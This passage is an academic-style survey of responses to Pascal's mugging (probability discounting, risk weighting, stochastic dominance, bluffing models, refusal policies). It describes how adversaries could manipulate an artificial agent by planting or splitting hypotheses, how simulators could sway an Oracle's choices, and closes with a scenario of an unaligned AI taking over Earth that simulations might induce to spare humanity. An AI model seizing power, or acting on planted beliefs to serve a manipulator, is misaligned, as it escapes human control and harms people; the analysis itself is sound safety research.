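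Defenders of a bound can also reply that even a very high one need not make an agent easy to rob. A comment under *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* suggests that if utilities are large but bounded, an agent hoping for an enormous payoff should keep its options open, stay sane and work out what is going on. An agent that pays a mugger then gives up some chance of reaching the best outcome another way. Suppose that five dollars, spent sensibly, would raise the probability of the best outcome instead of the worst by 10⁻¹⁵. Paying the mugger gives up at least 10⁻¹⁵ × 2M in expected utility, so the agent should pay only if its credence in the mugger's promise is above 10⁻¹⁵, however large the bound M is. This protects the agent only if it can estimate such tiny probabilities, and an adversary can try to influence those estimates too.

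## Ignoring very small probabilities

An agent that cannot trust its estimates of tiny probabilities might stop acting on them. Under probability discounting, the agent treats any probability below some threshold as zero when it makes a choice. It may still believe there is one chance in a quadrillion that the stranger is honest, and its utility may still be unbounded. But the stranger gains nothing by naming a larger number unless he can first make his story probable enough to reach the threshold.

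The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed the first version of the St Petersburg game in 1713, suggested this response to it, writing that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls". Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, reports the thresholds that later writers chose. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because reasonable people ignore that risk. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death at 47 and at 37, because it would worry nobody. The philosopher Bradley Monton recently proposed about 1 in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance of tossing 50 tails in a row. Monton thinks agents ought to ignore anything less likely, while Nicholas Smith, who also defends ignoring small probabilities, thinks agents are permitted but not required to do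 so.

In Bostrom's example, the victim gives the mugger's promise a credence of 10⁻¹⁶, so an agent using any of the three thresholds would ignore it. If a stranger's story has a credence of one in a trillion, an agent would ignore it only under Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold, since that credence is about 2,000 times Monton's threshold.

A threshold does harm when simulations take few resources to run. An agent that might be one of a million copies has a credence of about one in a million that it is in base reality. Under Buffon's threshold of one in 10,000, it ignores base reality, however much is at stake there. Simulators would need only a little over 10,000 copies to capture the agent, even if they put almost nothing at stake in the simulations.

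### Outcomes, states and tails

The simplest version, which Kosonen calls naive discounting, ignores improbable outcomes. The agent removes every outcome below the threshold, scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and maximises expected utility. It therefore sees no difference between nothing and a free ticket with a tiny chance of $1 million. It could use the ignored outcomes to break ties, but this does not solve the problem. Suppose the threshold is 3% and the agent can choose between two gambles:

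| Probability | 49% | 1% | 1% | 49% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Gamble B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

B is never worse than A and is sometimes better. But once the agent ignores the chance of $100, it calculates a 50/99 chance of $10 from A and a 49/98 chance of $10 from B. A then seems worth $5.05 and B only $5, so the agent chooses A.

The agent gets the right answer here if it ignores improbable states of the world instead of improbable outcomes. It drops both 1% columns, finds a tie and breaks it in favour of B. But what counts as one state depends on which options the agent is comparing. In another of Kosonen's examples, the threshold is 2% and a machine picks a number from 1 to 100. Option A pays $1,000 if the number is 1 or 2, option B always pays $10, and option C pays $1,000 if the number is 1 and $1 otherwise.

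Between A and B, the agent has no reason to separate 1 from 2, so it counts their combined probability of 2% and prefers A. Between B and C, it ignores the 1% chance of a 1 and prefers B. Between C and A, the numbers 1 and 2 lead to different results, so it ignores each of them and prefers C, which otherwise pays $1 instead of nothing. The agent therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It can avoid this cycle by using a single division of the states for all the available options, but then adding C to a choice between A and B makes it switch from A to B. A salesman could sell B by also offering C, which nobody would buy.

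Beckstead and Thomas discuss a tidier version, which Kosonen calls tail discounting. The agent ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and removes probability equal to the threshold from each end. This avoids the mistakes above. The outcome a mugger promises or threatens is usually at one of the ends, so the agent ignores it.

The promise survives if the agent already sees a fair chance of something equally good. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 10,000 and the agent gives a credence of 1 in 1,000 to an afterlife worth 10¹⁰⁰ utils. Most of that probability remains after the cut, so a mugger who offers to raise the chance of such a reward by 10⁻¹⁶ is offering about 10⁸⁴ expected utils. An adversary could therefore first plant a hypothesis that has an enormous payoff and is likely enough to pass the threshold, then sell tiny increases in its probability. The agent can prevent this by discounting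 only the gains and losses that each option would bring compared with doing nothing. But Kosonen notes that the agent must then sometimes fail to prefer a gamble that is at least as likely as its rival to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some.

Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that trouble of this kind is unavoidable. In some gambles, such as a lottery with a million different prizes, every outcome is improbable, and it would be absurd to ignore them all. A discounter therefore needs a precise procedure for deciding which improbable outcomes to ignore. Cibinel argues that any such procedure leads either to fanatical choices or to circular preferences. Tail discounting leads to fanatical choices about the afterlife, and ignoring states pair by pair leads to circular preferences among the three bets on a number.

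### Hiding a real danger

Whether the agent notices a danger can also depend on how someone describes it. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) discusses this problem as partition sensitivity. Suppose a factory boiler has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bursting this year. A burst would reduce utility by a million utils, and replacing the boiler would reduce it by 100. The agent ignores outcomes with a probability below 1 in 10,000. An engineer can report the danger as a single event or list 10,000 rivets, any of which might fail first.

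| Description | Dangers listed | Probability of each | Expected loss the agent counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boiler bursts | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The boiler bursts at a particular rivet | 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0 |

With the first description, the agent replaces the boiler. With the second, every danger is a thousand times too improbable to count, so it does nothing. An expected utility maximiser calculates an expected loss of 1,000 both times, because it adds up all the small contributions.

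Someone who wanted to keep the boiler running could therefore hide the danger without lying. They could split a true hypothesis into parts that are each improbable enough to be ignored, which is the reverse of planting a hypothesis.

One fix is to merge all outcomes that the agent values equally. The 10,000 bursts then become one outcome again, unless the manipulator points out that the repair bill differs by a cent depending on which rivet fails. The agent could also merge outcomes that are nearly equal in value, as *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests for gambles with a continuous range of payoffs. Each exact payoff in such a gamble has a probability of zero, but a neighbourhood of similar payoffs can have a probability above the threshold. The agent must then decide how wide a neighbourhood can be. If it is too narrow, the agent will again ignore the risk that the boiler bursts, and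 if it is wide enough to combine the mugger's reward with ordinary good luck, the agent will no longer ignore the reward.

Tail discounting works better because it depends on the total probability of the worst outcomes. The bursts make up the worst thousandth of the possibilities, however finely the report divides them. Ignoring the worst ten-thousandth removes only a tenth of the bursts' probability, so the agent still calculates an expected loss of about 900 and replaces the boiler.

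### Small risks that add up

Tail discounting does not help if the adversary divides the danger among many decisions. Suppose each use of a machine carries a 1 in 20,000 risk of disaster, half of Buffon's threshold. The agent ignores the risk every time, and after 100,000 uses the chance of at least one disaster is over 99%.

The decisions may also belong to different people. Kosonen imagines an asteroid that will hit the Earth unless one of many defence systems stops it. Each system costs a little to use and has a negligible chance of success, but if all of them were used, at least one would almost certainly work. If every operator ignores the small chance that their own system will succeed, nobody fires and the asteroid hits the Earth.

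Smith and Monton reply to problems with repeated choices that an agent should judge similar choices together. This works if the agent knows how long the series is, but an adversary has no reason to reveal this. In a case Kosonen calls Discounter's Ruin, the agent ignores probabilities below a threshold of just under 1%. It accepts a 1% chance of $10 at the risk of losing a cent. If it wins, it can exchange the $10 for a 1% chance of $10,000, and if it wins again, it can exchange that for a 1% chance of $10 million. Each offer's probability is above the threshold, and each offer looks good to the agent. By the fifth, the agent has accepted a one in 10 billion chance of the final prize, which it would have ignored if offered it at the start. An agent that knew about the whole series in advance could refuse the first offer.

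Foresight does not protect the agent from another money pump, which Kosonen considers a difficult challenge for probability discounting. Suppose the threshold is 2% and the agent holds a ticket with a 98% chance of paying $1. Otherwise, the ticket becomes a coin toss between winning $1 and losing $1 million, but the agent can decline the toss and get nothing.

If the agent reaches the coin toss, it will walk away, because a 50% chance of losing $1 million is far above the threshold. It knows this in advance, so the ticket gives it a 98% chance of $1. Without the right to walk away, the ticket would give it a 99% chance of $1 and a 1% chance of losing $1 million, which it ignores. The agent will therefore pay about a cent to give up the right, even though it could get the same gamble for free by keeping the right and not using it. It also takes on an expected loss of about $10,000, which goes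 to whoever is on the other side of the coin toss.

The agent could save the cent by resolving never to walk away and sticking to the plan. It would then have to accept an even chance of losing $1 million for the sake of winning $1. Kosonen argues that no reasonable view recommends this, and the loss could be arbitrarily large.

### Where a threshold could come from

Each of these thresholds either permits some fanatical choices or rules out some that aren't fanatical. With unbounded utility and Monton's threshold, an agent would give up any sure finite good for a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance of a large enough payoff, but would give up nothing for a slightly lower chance. An adversary therefore knows what probability to aim for. Once a little forged evidence raises a story's probability above the threshold, the adversary can set the stakes at will. A vague threshold would be harder to locate,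 but the adversary could aim for a higher probability.

Smith argues for a threshold on the grounds that real agents cannot work out exact probabilities, so any rule for them must allow a small margin of error. Since everyone agrees that an agent may ignore an outcome with a probability of zero, Smith concludes that it may also ignore one whose probability is within that margin of zero. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, replies that the new rule would need a margin too, so an agent that may ignore anything below ε may also ignore anything below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually everything. Wilkinson also reads Smith as allowing the threshold for any gamble with finitely many outcomes to be set below the probability of its least likely outcome. This version would limit what an agent should pay to play the St Petersburg game, but it would not protect the agent from a mugger, whose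 offer has only a few outcomes.

Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* also tries to justify ignoring very small probabilities by appealing to what agents can know. It considers the objection, among others, that this rule gives no guidance when the options differ only in possibilities whose probabilities fall below the threshold.

In a recent preprint, *Bounding the Long Tail*, Razdan proposes "epsilon-screening", in which an artificial agent discards every outcome with a probability below ε before it calculates expected utilities. Engineers would set ε no lower than the probability that the agent's own reasoning or perception has failed, which might be 10⁻¹⁰ for a well-designed system. Razdan argues that if a hypothesis is less likely than such a failure, no evidence can make it the more likely of the two, because a failure could explain the same evidence.

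Tying the threshold to the agent's reliability is less arbitrary than tying it to the death rate of 56-year-olds, but the same argument would make the agent dismiss hypotheses it should accept. Any given order of a shuffled pack of cards has a prior probability of about 1 in 8 × 10⁶⁷. An agent that turns over the cards can still be confident of the order it sees, because a malfunction could have shown it any other order. A hypothesis can also matter even if it is less probable than a malfunction. If a malfunction gives the agent no more reason to pay than to refuse, it has no stakes and doesn't affect the decision.

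Epsilon-screening would also be easy to attack. Razdan counts malicious deception as a kind of failure and suggests adjusting ε where deception is frequent. An agent that deals with strangers online might put the chance that someone is deceiving it at 1 in 100. With ε that high, it would ignore most real catastrophes, so an attacker could cause this just by making many clumsy attempts to fool it. Razdan responds to the general worry about ignored catastrophes by saying that most have probabilities far above realistic failure rates, and that separate safety analyses can deal with the others. This is plausible if ε stays near 10⁻¹⁰. But then a mugger can succeed if the agent gives his claim a credence of only one in a billion, unless the designers also bound the agent's utility, which Razdan recommends but treats as optional.

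The screen also checks outcomes one at a time, so, as in the rivet example, it can miss a danger that is split into many descriptions, each with a probability below ε. With ε at 10⁻¹⁰, hiding the boiler's 1 in 1,000 danger this way would take over 10 million descriptions, which a computer could easily generate. Razdan leaves tests in simulated environments with deceptive actors to future work.

### Risk-weighted utility

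An agent can also give small probabilities less weight without ignoring them. In Buchak's theory, the agent starts from the worst outcome of a gamble and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. For a gamble with a worse outcome x and a better outcome y, which has probability p:

value = U(x) + r(p) × [U(y) − U(x)]

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. The cautious agent that squares its probabilities has r(p) = p². Squaring can keep it out of a chance gamble with a fixed prize, such as drilling for oil at very long odds, but a mugger can make up for the agent's caution by promising a larger prize.

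Caution makes the agent more vulnerable to threats. Suppose a mugger threatens a loss of N utils, and the agent's credence in the threat is p. If the agent refuses, the better outcome is that nothing happens, which has probability 1 − p. The cautious agent squares this probability, so it values refusing at −N + (1 − p)² × N, or about −2pN when p is small. An expected utility maximiser would value refusing at −pN, so the mugger can sway the cautious agent with a threat about half as large.

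Wilkinson notes that Buchak's theory avoids fanaticism if the risk function r treats some probabilities above zero as zero. To block threats, r would also have to treat probabilities close to 1 as 1. The agent would then ignore both tails and face the problems that this brings.

### Stochastic dominance

The philosopher Christian Tarsney has explored a more permissive rule, under which an agent may choose any option that is not stochastically dominated. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely to. In the first table of this section, B dominates A because both have a 51% chance of at least $10, but B has a 2% chance of $100 and A only 1%.

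Paying a mugger does not normally dominate refusing, because an agent that keeps its wallet is more likely to end up with at least the value of a wallet, so the agent may refuse. This can change if the agent cares about the total value of everything and is uncertain about the rest of the world. Suppose the wallet is worth v. Keeping it lifts the total above a given level only if the value of the rest of the world falls short of that level by less than v. Paying has a probability p of lifting the total above that level even from far below. If the agent's uncertainty is wide enough, the value of the rest of the world is very unlikely to fall within that narrow gap, and paying dominates.

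For a bell-like distribution with exponential tails, this happens when the spread is greater than about v/p and the promised payoff is several times larger than the spread. If the wallet is worth one util and the agent's credence in the mugger's claim is 10⁻¹⁶, the spread must exceed about 10¹⁶ utils. The spread is probably far smaller than this for an agent that cares only about its own life, but it might not be for one that cares about every life in the universe.

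This rule gives some protection against a deliberate attack. If the agent's uncertainty is narrow enough, a mugger can never oblige it to pay by naming a larger number. But the rule also permits paying, so the agent needs another reason to refuse, and it may ignore real dangers that are as improbable as the mugger's story. Kosonen points out that with enough background uncertainty, the rule requires fanatical choices. An adversary could therefore try to widen the agent's uncertainty by persuading it that distant galaxies might contain enormous amounts of happiness or misery.

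### What a rule against fanaticism gives up

Wilkinson thinks it is better to accept fanaticism. He asks the reader to choose between a charity that will certainly save one life for $2,000 and research with a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the far future. Most people find it absurd to fund the research, but Wilkinson argues that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a false positive rate of 1 in 100 as when the rate was 1 in a million.

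His arguments do not assume that agents should maximise expected utility. Each starts from premises that seem hard to deny, and anyone who adopts a rule against fanaticism has to reject at least one premise of each argument.

| Argument | Premises, besides consistent ranking |
|---|---|
| Small trades | A large enough increase in the payoff makes up for a tiny loss of probability |
| Scale | Multiplying all the values by the same number does not change a ranking, and tiny changes in probability do not make an enormous difference |
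| Distant places | A much higher chance of more good is better, and things one cannot affect do not matter |
| Learning more | Dominance holds, fixed facts about distant places do not matter, and one should not prefer an option that one would not prefer whatever one learned |

The first row gives the argument behind the devil's trades. The second divides the opponents of fanaticism into two groups. They all hold that for some sure good and some tiny probability, no payoff at that probability is better than the sure good. If a smaller sure good would lose to a gamble at that probability, then multiplying all the values until the smaller good equals the larger one reverses the ranking, although the choice has the same structure. Bounded utility has this result.

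Now suppose that a tiny probability of a payoff, however large, is never better than a sure good, however small. Then somewhere between that tiny probability and certainty there are two probabilities, as close together as one likes, where any payoff at the lower one is no better than a trivial payoff at the higher one. Ignoring all probabilities below a threshold has this result.

The third argument comes from Beckstead and Thomas. Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) examines it step by step. Suppose one option has a 10% chance of creating a million lives, and another has a 0.1% chance of creating a thousand, in a different state of the world. The first is clearly better. Now suppose a distant galaxy will contain a thousand happy lives in exactly those cases where the first option would succeed, whichever option the agent chooses. Counting these lives too, the first option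 gives a 10% chance of 1,001,000 lives, and the second gives a 10.1% chance of 1,000. If the galaxy does not affect which option is better, the first is still better, so the agent should accept a slightly lower probability for a much larger payoff. Repeating such trades leads to fanaticism.

Russell objects that the premise about distant places conflicts with stochastic dominance. Let W be a St Petersburg game that creates 2, 4, 8 or more lives, and let X be a game with the same probabilities that always creates one life fewer. W is better than X, so if distant places do not matter, a W game here and another in a distant galaxy must be better than an X game in each place.

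But suppose both W games depend on the same coin tosses, and an extra coin decides the X games. On heads, the nearby X game creates one life and the distant one creates one fewer than twice as many as each W game. On tails, they swap. Each X game still has the right probabilities. The pair of W games would have to be better than the pair of X games, even though both pairs always create the same total number of lives.

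A defender of the argument can restrict the premise to gambles with finitely many outcomes, and the restricted premise still leads to fanaticism. Russell asks what could justify that restriction. If distant events are irrelevant because the agent cannot affect them, the number of ways they could turn out should make no difference.

In the last argument, enough background uncertainty makes a long-shot gamble dominate a sure good. Suppose the agent should prefer the gamble only if it would also prefer it after learning some possible fact about the rest of the world. Then there must be such a fact. But fixed facts about distant places do not affect which option is better, so the gamble is better whatever those facts are. An opponent of fanaticism who accepts dominance can avoid this conclusion only by letting events in ancient Egypt affect what to do today, or by preferring a gamble that the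 agent knows it would not prefer if it learned more.

Here too, Russell finds that the premises conflict with the conclusion, for much the same reason that Lin lost money on her trip. A fanatic prefers an unplayed St Petersburg game to any result of a second one. The premise about learning then implies that the second game is no better than the first, but if the second always creates one more life than the first, dominance implies that it is better. Fanatics therefore cannot accept both the premise about learning and dominance, although weaker versions of that premise still support their view. Russell does not know whether fanaticism is true and finds every consistent position very strange.

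Wilkinson also answers Monton's argument that people live only once, so they cannot expect long-odds gambles to average out. Wilkinson replies that many people make moral choices, and if all of them maximise expected value, even fanatical choices will eventually succeed. This holds only if the odds are real and there are enough choices. In a dialogue by Kosonen, Satan travels from planet to planet offering a gamble that brings a billion years of torture if it fails and an immense number of happy planets if it succeeds. Everyone accepts, because he can always promise more. But he has made the chance of success so small that, even with so many planets taking part, the universe will almost certainly end up without any joy.

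## Promises, threats and policies of refusal

In Kosonen's dialogue, Satan can always find terms that a planet will accept, because he knows how its inhabitants make decisions. The repairs discussed so far change the agent's credences, its utilities or the probabilities it acts on. But whoever plants a hypothesis also has something to gain or lose, and chooses what to say by predicting how the agent will respond. An agent that takes this into account can learn something from a stranger's approach, and can sometimes influence which strangers approach it.

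### Offers, threats and bluffs

Matolcsi qualified his remark that expected values are not hackable. He says that if the simulators build a large simulation, or promise things in the world outside it, they are offering "a fair deal" that should influence one's decisions. He would like humanity to make such deals, provided it gets a reasonable share of the value. The Oracle's owners got a bad deal because they gave up territory for one favourable observation.

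Whether a deal is fair depends partly on what happens if the agent refuses. Suppose someone asks an agent for something worth 1 util. The table compares each result with what would have happened if nobody had approached the agent.

| Approach | Agent complies | Agent refuses | Advantage of complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest offer of 10 utils | +9 | 0 | 9 |
| Genuine threat to destroy 10 utils | −1 | −10 | 9 |
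| Bluff | −1 | 0 | −1 |

An expected utility maximiser treats the offer and the threat alike, because complying is better than refusing by 9 in both cases. The stakes of a hypothesis are a difference in value between actions, so they cannot distinguish the offer from the threat. Only the offer leaves the agent better off than if nobody had approached it. The fair-deal claim therefore holds for honest offers but not for threats or bluffs.

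Even an honest offer can be a bad deal for the agent. At the break-even point for simulation capture, the simulators give exactly as much as the agent gives up, so they keep the whole benefit of the trade. The agent in base reality also gets nothing for the territory it surrenders, because everything the simulators give goes to its simulated copies. Such a trade can be fair only to an agent that cares about what happens both in base reality and in the simulations.

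### How bluffers choose a number

An honest offer and a bluff can sound the same, so the agent has to estimate how many offers are honest. *Counting on numbers* (Baumann 2009) replies to Bostrom with a game. The first player names a number n, then the second names a number m and wins if m × 1/n is greater than 1. The second player only has to name a larger number, so few people would agree to go first. In Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging*, Pascal goes first by stating his credence before he hears the promise.

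*Pascal's Mugging and the order of quantification* similarly argues that credence in a promise should depend on the amount promised. It suggests, without proof, that someone who claims to be able to do 10 times as much is at least 10 times less likely to be telling the truth. A model of bluffing shows how far the mugger's incentives can justify this claim.

In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) use Bayes' rule to argue that the mugger's request is evidence against his having magic powers. Suppose the agent thinks that one stranger in a trillion has such powers and keeps promises. Such a stranger has little use for a wallet, so the probability that he would ask for one is only 1 in 10,000, while the probability that an ordinary stranger would ask, as a swindle, is 1 in 100. Once a stranger asks, the agent's credence that he has the powers and keeps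 promises falls from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁴ / 10⁻² = 10⁻¹⁴.

The agent's decision, however, depends on its credence that the stranger both has the powers and wants to exchange a reward for this wallet. Before the request, this credence was 10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻¹⁶. Afterwards it is 10⁻¹⁴, 100 times higher, so the request is evidence for the deal even though it is evidence against magic. In any case, the request changes the credence only by a fixed factor, and a promise of 10¹⁵ utils still has an expected value of 10.

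The agent can learn more from the size of the promise, because bluffers choose it. Suppose the agent expects one honest offer of each size and a trillion bluffers, who are free to name any size. The wallet is worth 1 util. If 99 bluffers promise 1,000 utils, an offer of that size has a 1 in 100 chance of being honest and an expected value of 10 utils, so the agent hands over the wallet. This attracts more bluffers. Once there are 999 of them, the expected value is 1 util and the agent no longer has a reason to hand it over. Bluffers then move on to larger promises, until the agent's credence in a promise of n utils has fallen to about 1/n for those too. Competition among bluffers can produce the same rate of decline as a leverage penalty, without Hanson's argument about how few people can have great influence.

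This works only while there are enough bluffers.

| Promise in utils | Bluffers needed to bring its expected value down to 1 | Expected value if all 10¹² bluffers make this promise |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | about 10⁶ | 0.000001 |
| 10¹² | about 10¹² | 1 |
| 10¹⁸ | about 10¹⁸ | 1,000,000 |

Above a trillion utils, there are too few bluffers to drive the agent's credence down to 1/n. Even if all of them promise 10¹⁸ utils, the agent will pay every one. On the model's assumptions this is the right choice, since one stranger in a trillion delivers 10¹⁸ utils. But the model assumes that honest offers of 10¹⁸ utils are as common as honest offers of 1,000, which is doubtful. The agent is safe from every promise only if its credence falls at least as fast as 1/n, so once there are no more bluffers to lower it, honest offers must become rarer at least that fast.

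There is some reason to expect honest offers to become rarer as the promised reward grows. Someone who intends to keep a promise wants to give as little as possible, while a bluffer can promise any amount, so an extravagant offer suggests a bluff. But if an honest magician knows that the agent's credence in his promise is 10⁻¹⁴, he has to promise more than 10¹⁴ utils to interest it. The agent's own scepticism would then explain the extravagant offer. A magician who can produce happiness effortlessly would also have no reason to promise less.

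In Hiller and Hasan's continuation of Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal simply adopts a falling credence. He gives a promise of x days of bliss a credence of 1/(10⁶ × (x + 1,000)), so no single promise is worth his wallet. Since he doesn't yet know what the mugger will promise, he also gives each x a probability of 1/2ˣ. The mugger then introduces his Boss, who has arranged for 2ˣ colleagues to silently make the same promise. The 2ˣ cancels the 1/2ˣ, and the expected gain becomes infinite. It stays infinite even if Pascal divides it by 1,000 quadrillion because the story is so absurd.

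Pascal can get a finite answer again by making his credence fall like 1/2ˣ. The mugger objects that Pascal chose this function only to avoid paying, and that hearing about the Boss's greater powers could force him to choose another. The objection has some force, although Pascal did learn something new when the colleagues appeared.

Real swindlers also choose their stories for effect, but they seldom name the largest possible number. Levy (2025), in *Betting on Scams*, explains why an implausible story can help them. Sending millions of messages costs them almost nothing, but handling each reply takes time, and an obviously absurd story drives away people who would have backed out later.

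Levy argues that other victims see through much of the story and bet on it anyway. Eve, a lonely woman, met a supposed soldier on a dating app. He sent her a picture of a box of gold bars and asked for £5,000 to ship it to England. She did not send the £5,000, but later sent him £1,200 for travel. People often spend a few dollars on a lottery ticket, but rarely thousands at such odds. In Levy's view, a scam is more tempting than a lottery because the victim can enjoy the thought that the prize is already real and someone loves her now. This hypothesis is speculative. To test it, Levy proposes an experiment in which a partner who sometimes lies tells gamblers that they have already won.

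If Levy is right, a swindler who targets people gains more by making the story attractive than by promising another trillion days of happiness. If the target is instead an expected utility maximiser with unbounded utility, the swindler's easier option is always to promise more days.

### Opposite possibilities

Refusing to pay the mugger might also bring a reward. In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, a stranger suggests that one of the mugger's companions might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for keeping his wallet. Pascal sees no reason to think this any less likely than the mugger keeping his promise. This "many muggers" reply is modeled on the many-gods objection to Pascal's Wager. On this view, the mugger's trick is to draw attention to a remote possibility that favors paying and leave out similar ones that favor refusing.

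The reply does not require Pascal to ignore small probabilities in general. A frivolous drive has a tiny chance of making climate change worse and a smaller chance of making it better, so the difference counts against driving. Likewise, Pascal should step away from a mugger who might knock him out, since stepping away makes being knocked out less likely and no opposite possibility offsets that benefit.

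However, as with the threat in Yudkowsky's version, a slight imbalance stops the rewards from cancelling completely. Suppose the agent's credence that paying brings the reward is 10⁻¹⁴, and its credence that refusing brings the same reward is lower by one part in a million. The difference is 10⁻²⁰, so a promise of 10²¹ utils still has an expected value of 10. To persuade the agent, the mugger must promise a million times more than if nothing cancelled, which only means adding six zeros to the offer.

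Hiller and Hasan answer that Pascal, from his own position, has no reason to assign a greater total value to either side. But lacking such a reason does not show that the two totals are equal. The request also gives him a weak reason to favour one side, since a magician who asks for a wallet in return for a reward is probably more likely to reward people who hand it over than people who don't. Someone who thinks such a magician is more likely to be testing people for greed has an equally strong reason to refuse.

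The same dispute arises over what simulators want. A commenter on *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case* pointed out that the Oracle might be in a simulation run by humans who had won the war and wanted to counteract the aliens' supporters. The commenter argued that without evidence about who is running the simulation, the Oracle has no reason to favour either side. Matolcsi replied that this total agnosticism is not enough, because all possible simulators would gain if humanity gave power to an AI that served them. The Oracle could therefore predict how simulators would try to influence that decision without knowing what any particular simulator wants.

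"All" is probably too strong. Any simulators who share humanity's values would do better if humanity kept its power, because the AI would divide its efforts among everyone. But the reply still works if most of the simulators' influence favours the handover, which is plausible if human values are unusual, as they are in the story.

### Refusing as a policy

People who make threats only because threats work will not threaten an agent they know will refuse. Suppose every threat demands 1 util. An agent with a reputation for giving in receives 100 threats a year and loses 100 utils. An agent with a reputation for refusing receives only two, from people who have not heard of its reputation or don't care about it. Each of these people has a 1 in 10 chance of following through, which would destroy 50 utils, so the agent expects to lose 2 × 0.1 × 50 = 10 utils a year.

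An agent that considered each threat separately would pay, because it would lose 5 expected utils by refusing and 1 by paying. The policy of refusing is better because it prevents 98 other threats. Mowshowitz's *Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky)* relies partly on this kind of reasoning, and Levy's account of "recovery scammers" illustrates it. These scammers search forums where victims have described their losses, and offer to get the money back for a fee.

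The advantage of refusing can disappear if the threatened harm has no limit. Suppose the two people who still threaten the refuser each have a 10⁻¹⁴ chance of being able and willing to destroy 10²⁰ utils. The refuser's expected loss is then two million utils a year, compared with 100 for an agent that pays everyone. An expected utility maximiser can therefore rely on refusal only if its credence in threats that the policy does not deter falls at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the size of the threatened harm.

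Planning ahead does not avoid this condition. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), Pascal has just lost his wallet, and his friend Arnauld warns him that a gang is preying on people who maximise expected utility. Pascal makes a plan for the next mugger and binds himself to it. The best plan by his present standards is to pay again, because whatever credence he has when they meet, the mugger will promise enough to make the deal worthwhile.

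Arnauld then suggests that Pascal may misjudge tiny probabilities. Suppose half of all muggers deserve a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ and half deserve 10⁻²⁰, but Pascal guesses which is which no better than chance. Each mugger promises enough that Pascal estimates a 50% expected profit.

| Pascal's estimate | Days promised | Expected value at the average credence |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | about 0.75 |
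| 10⁻²⁰ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | about 7,500 |

The wallet is worth 1, so Pascal should plan to refuse muggers who seem relatively honest and pay those who seem most dishonest. More realistic assumptions about his errors give a similar result. In one version, he should divide an estimate of 10⁻¹² by 225, which is enough to make him refuse an apparent hundredfold return but not a thousandfold one. Russell's model takes the supply of muggers as given, but refusing helps to the extent that it reduces that supply.

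A policy of refusing only threats would also leave the agent open to promises like the one in Bostrom's dialogue, and a mugger can often make a threat look like a promise. An offer to prevent a disaster is a threat if the mugger arranged the disaster in order to sell his help, but the agent may have the same evidence as if the disaster had been coming anyway. Refusing everyone would avoid this difficulty, but the agent would then reject every honest offer too.

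Threats can also be harder to disprove than promises, so a false threat can remain credible for longer. According to a discussion under Wyeth's 2025 post, an agent that complies will find out whether a promised reward arrives, but not whether anyone would have carried out a threat. A false promise can still do just as much harm if the agent must hand over all its power before it learns the truth.

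### When the agent cannot trust its beliefs

Refusal looks especially promising against simulators, who can study how an agent decides before they choose whether to simulate it. In a comment on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, one reader suggested that the malign-prior argument may be more of a problem for decision theory than for the theory of belief. Simulators copy an agent's observations only if they expect to influence it, so they have no reason to simulate an agent that would ignore their simulation. The commenter concluded that an agent that reasons this way has zero probability of being in such a simulation.

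Another commenter asked where the agent would get its model of the situation. The agent needs a model before it can apply any decision theory, and it builds that model from its prior, which the simulators may have influenced. To the agent, the malign hypotheses are just beliefs about how the world is. It cannot decide to act independently of its beliefs on the grounds that they were planted to manipulate it, because that suspicion is another belief.

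The first commenter was thinking of an agent that reasons explicitly about a demon who might be simulating it and might punish it. The second asked what would happen if a model whose workings the agent could not inspect suddenly predicted a loss of 10¹⁰ utils from most available actions. They did not agree, partly because nobody has a precise theory of what it means for an agent to suppose that its own reasoning ignores something.

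These accounts describe different kinds of agent. An agent whose hypotheses include the simulators and their motives, as the Oracle's do, can work out that refusing would remove the simulators' reason for acting. An agent whose model predicts only that an action will be disastrous cannot tell whether the disaster is natural or someone's threat, so it does not know whether to apply its policy of refusal. Even the first agent relies on its prior to judge whether the simulators can predict its refusal and whether they have other reasons to simulate it.

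Another reply in the discussion was that agents that consider only what their own actions cause are less exposed to such bargains, because they take account only of the universe they believe they are in. But if such an agent became convinced that 99.9% of its copies are in simulations that reward obedience, it would expect obedience to cause a reward, so it would obey. Whether it should have believed this depends on its prior, which decision theory does not supply.

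### Paying an AI to spare humanity

Matolcsi's proposal for dealing with dangerous AI, in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), tests these distinctions in practice. In Matolcsi's scenario, an AI with goals its makers did not intend takes over the Earth. In other possible worlds, humanity builds an AI that shares human values and settles a large part of the universe. Matolcsi proposes that people in the successful worlds run many simulations of societies that are about to build powerful AI.

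If a simulated AI takes over and changes its own code so that it will let humans live freely for at least a billion years, the simulators give it 10 planets in the real universe. If it starts harming people, or tests whether it is in a simulation before making the change, the most it can expect is a computer to run on. An AI that takes over in base reality cannot rule out that it is in one of these simulations. Let s be its credence that it is, and suppose it values every planet equally. If it spares humanity, it gains 10 planets with probability s and gives up one with probability 1 − s, so it should spare humanity if s is above 1/11, or about 9%.

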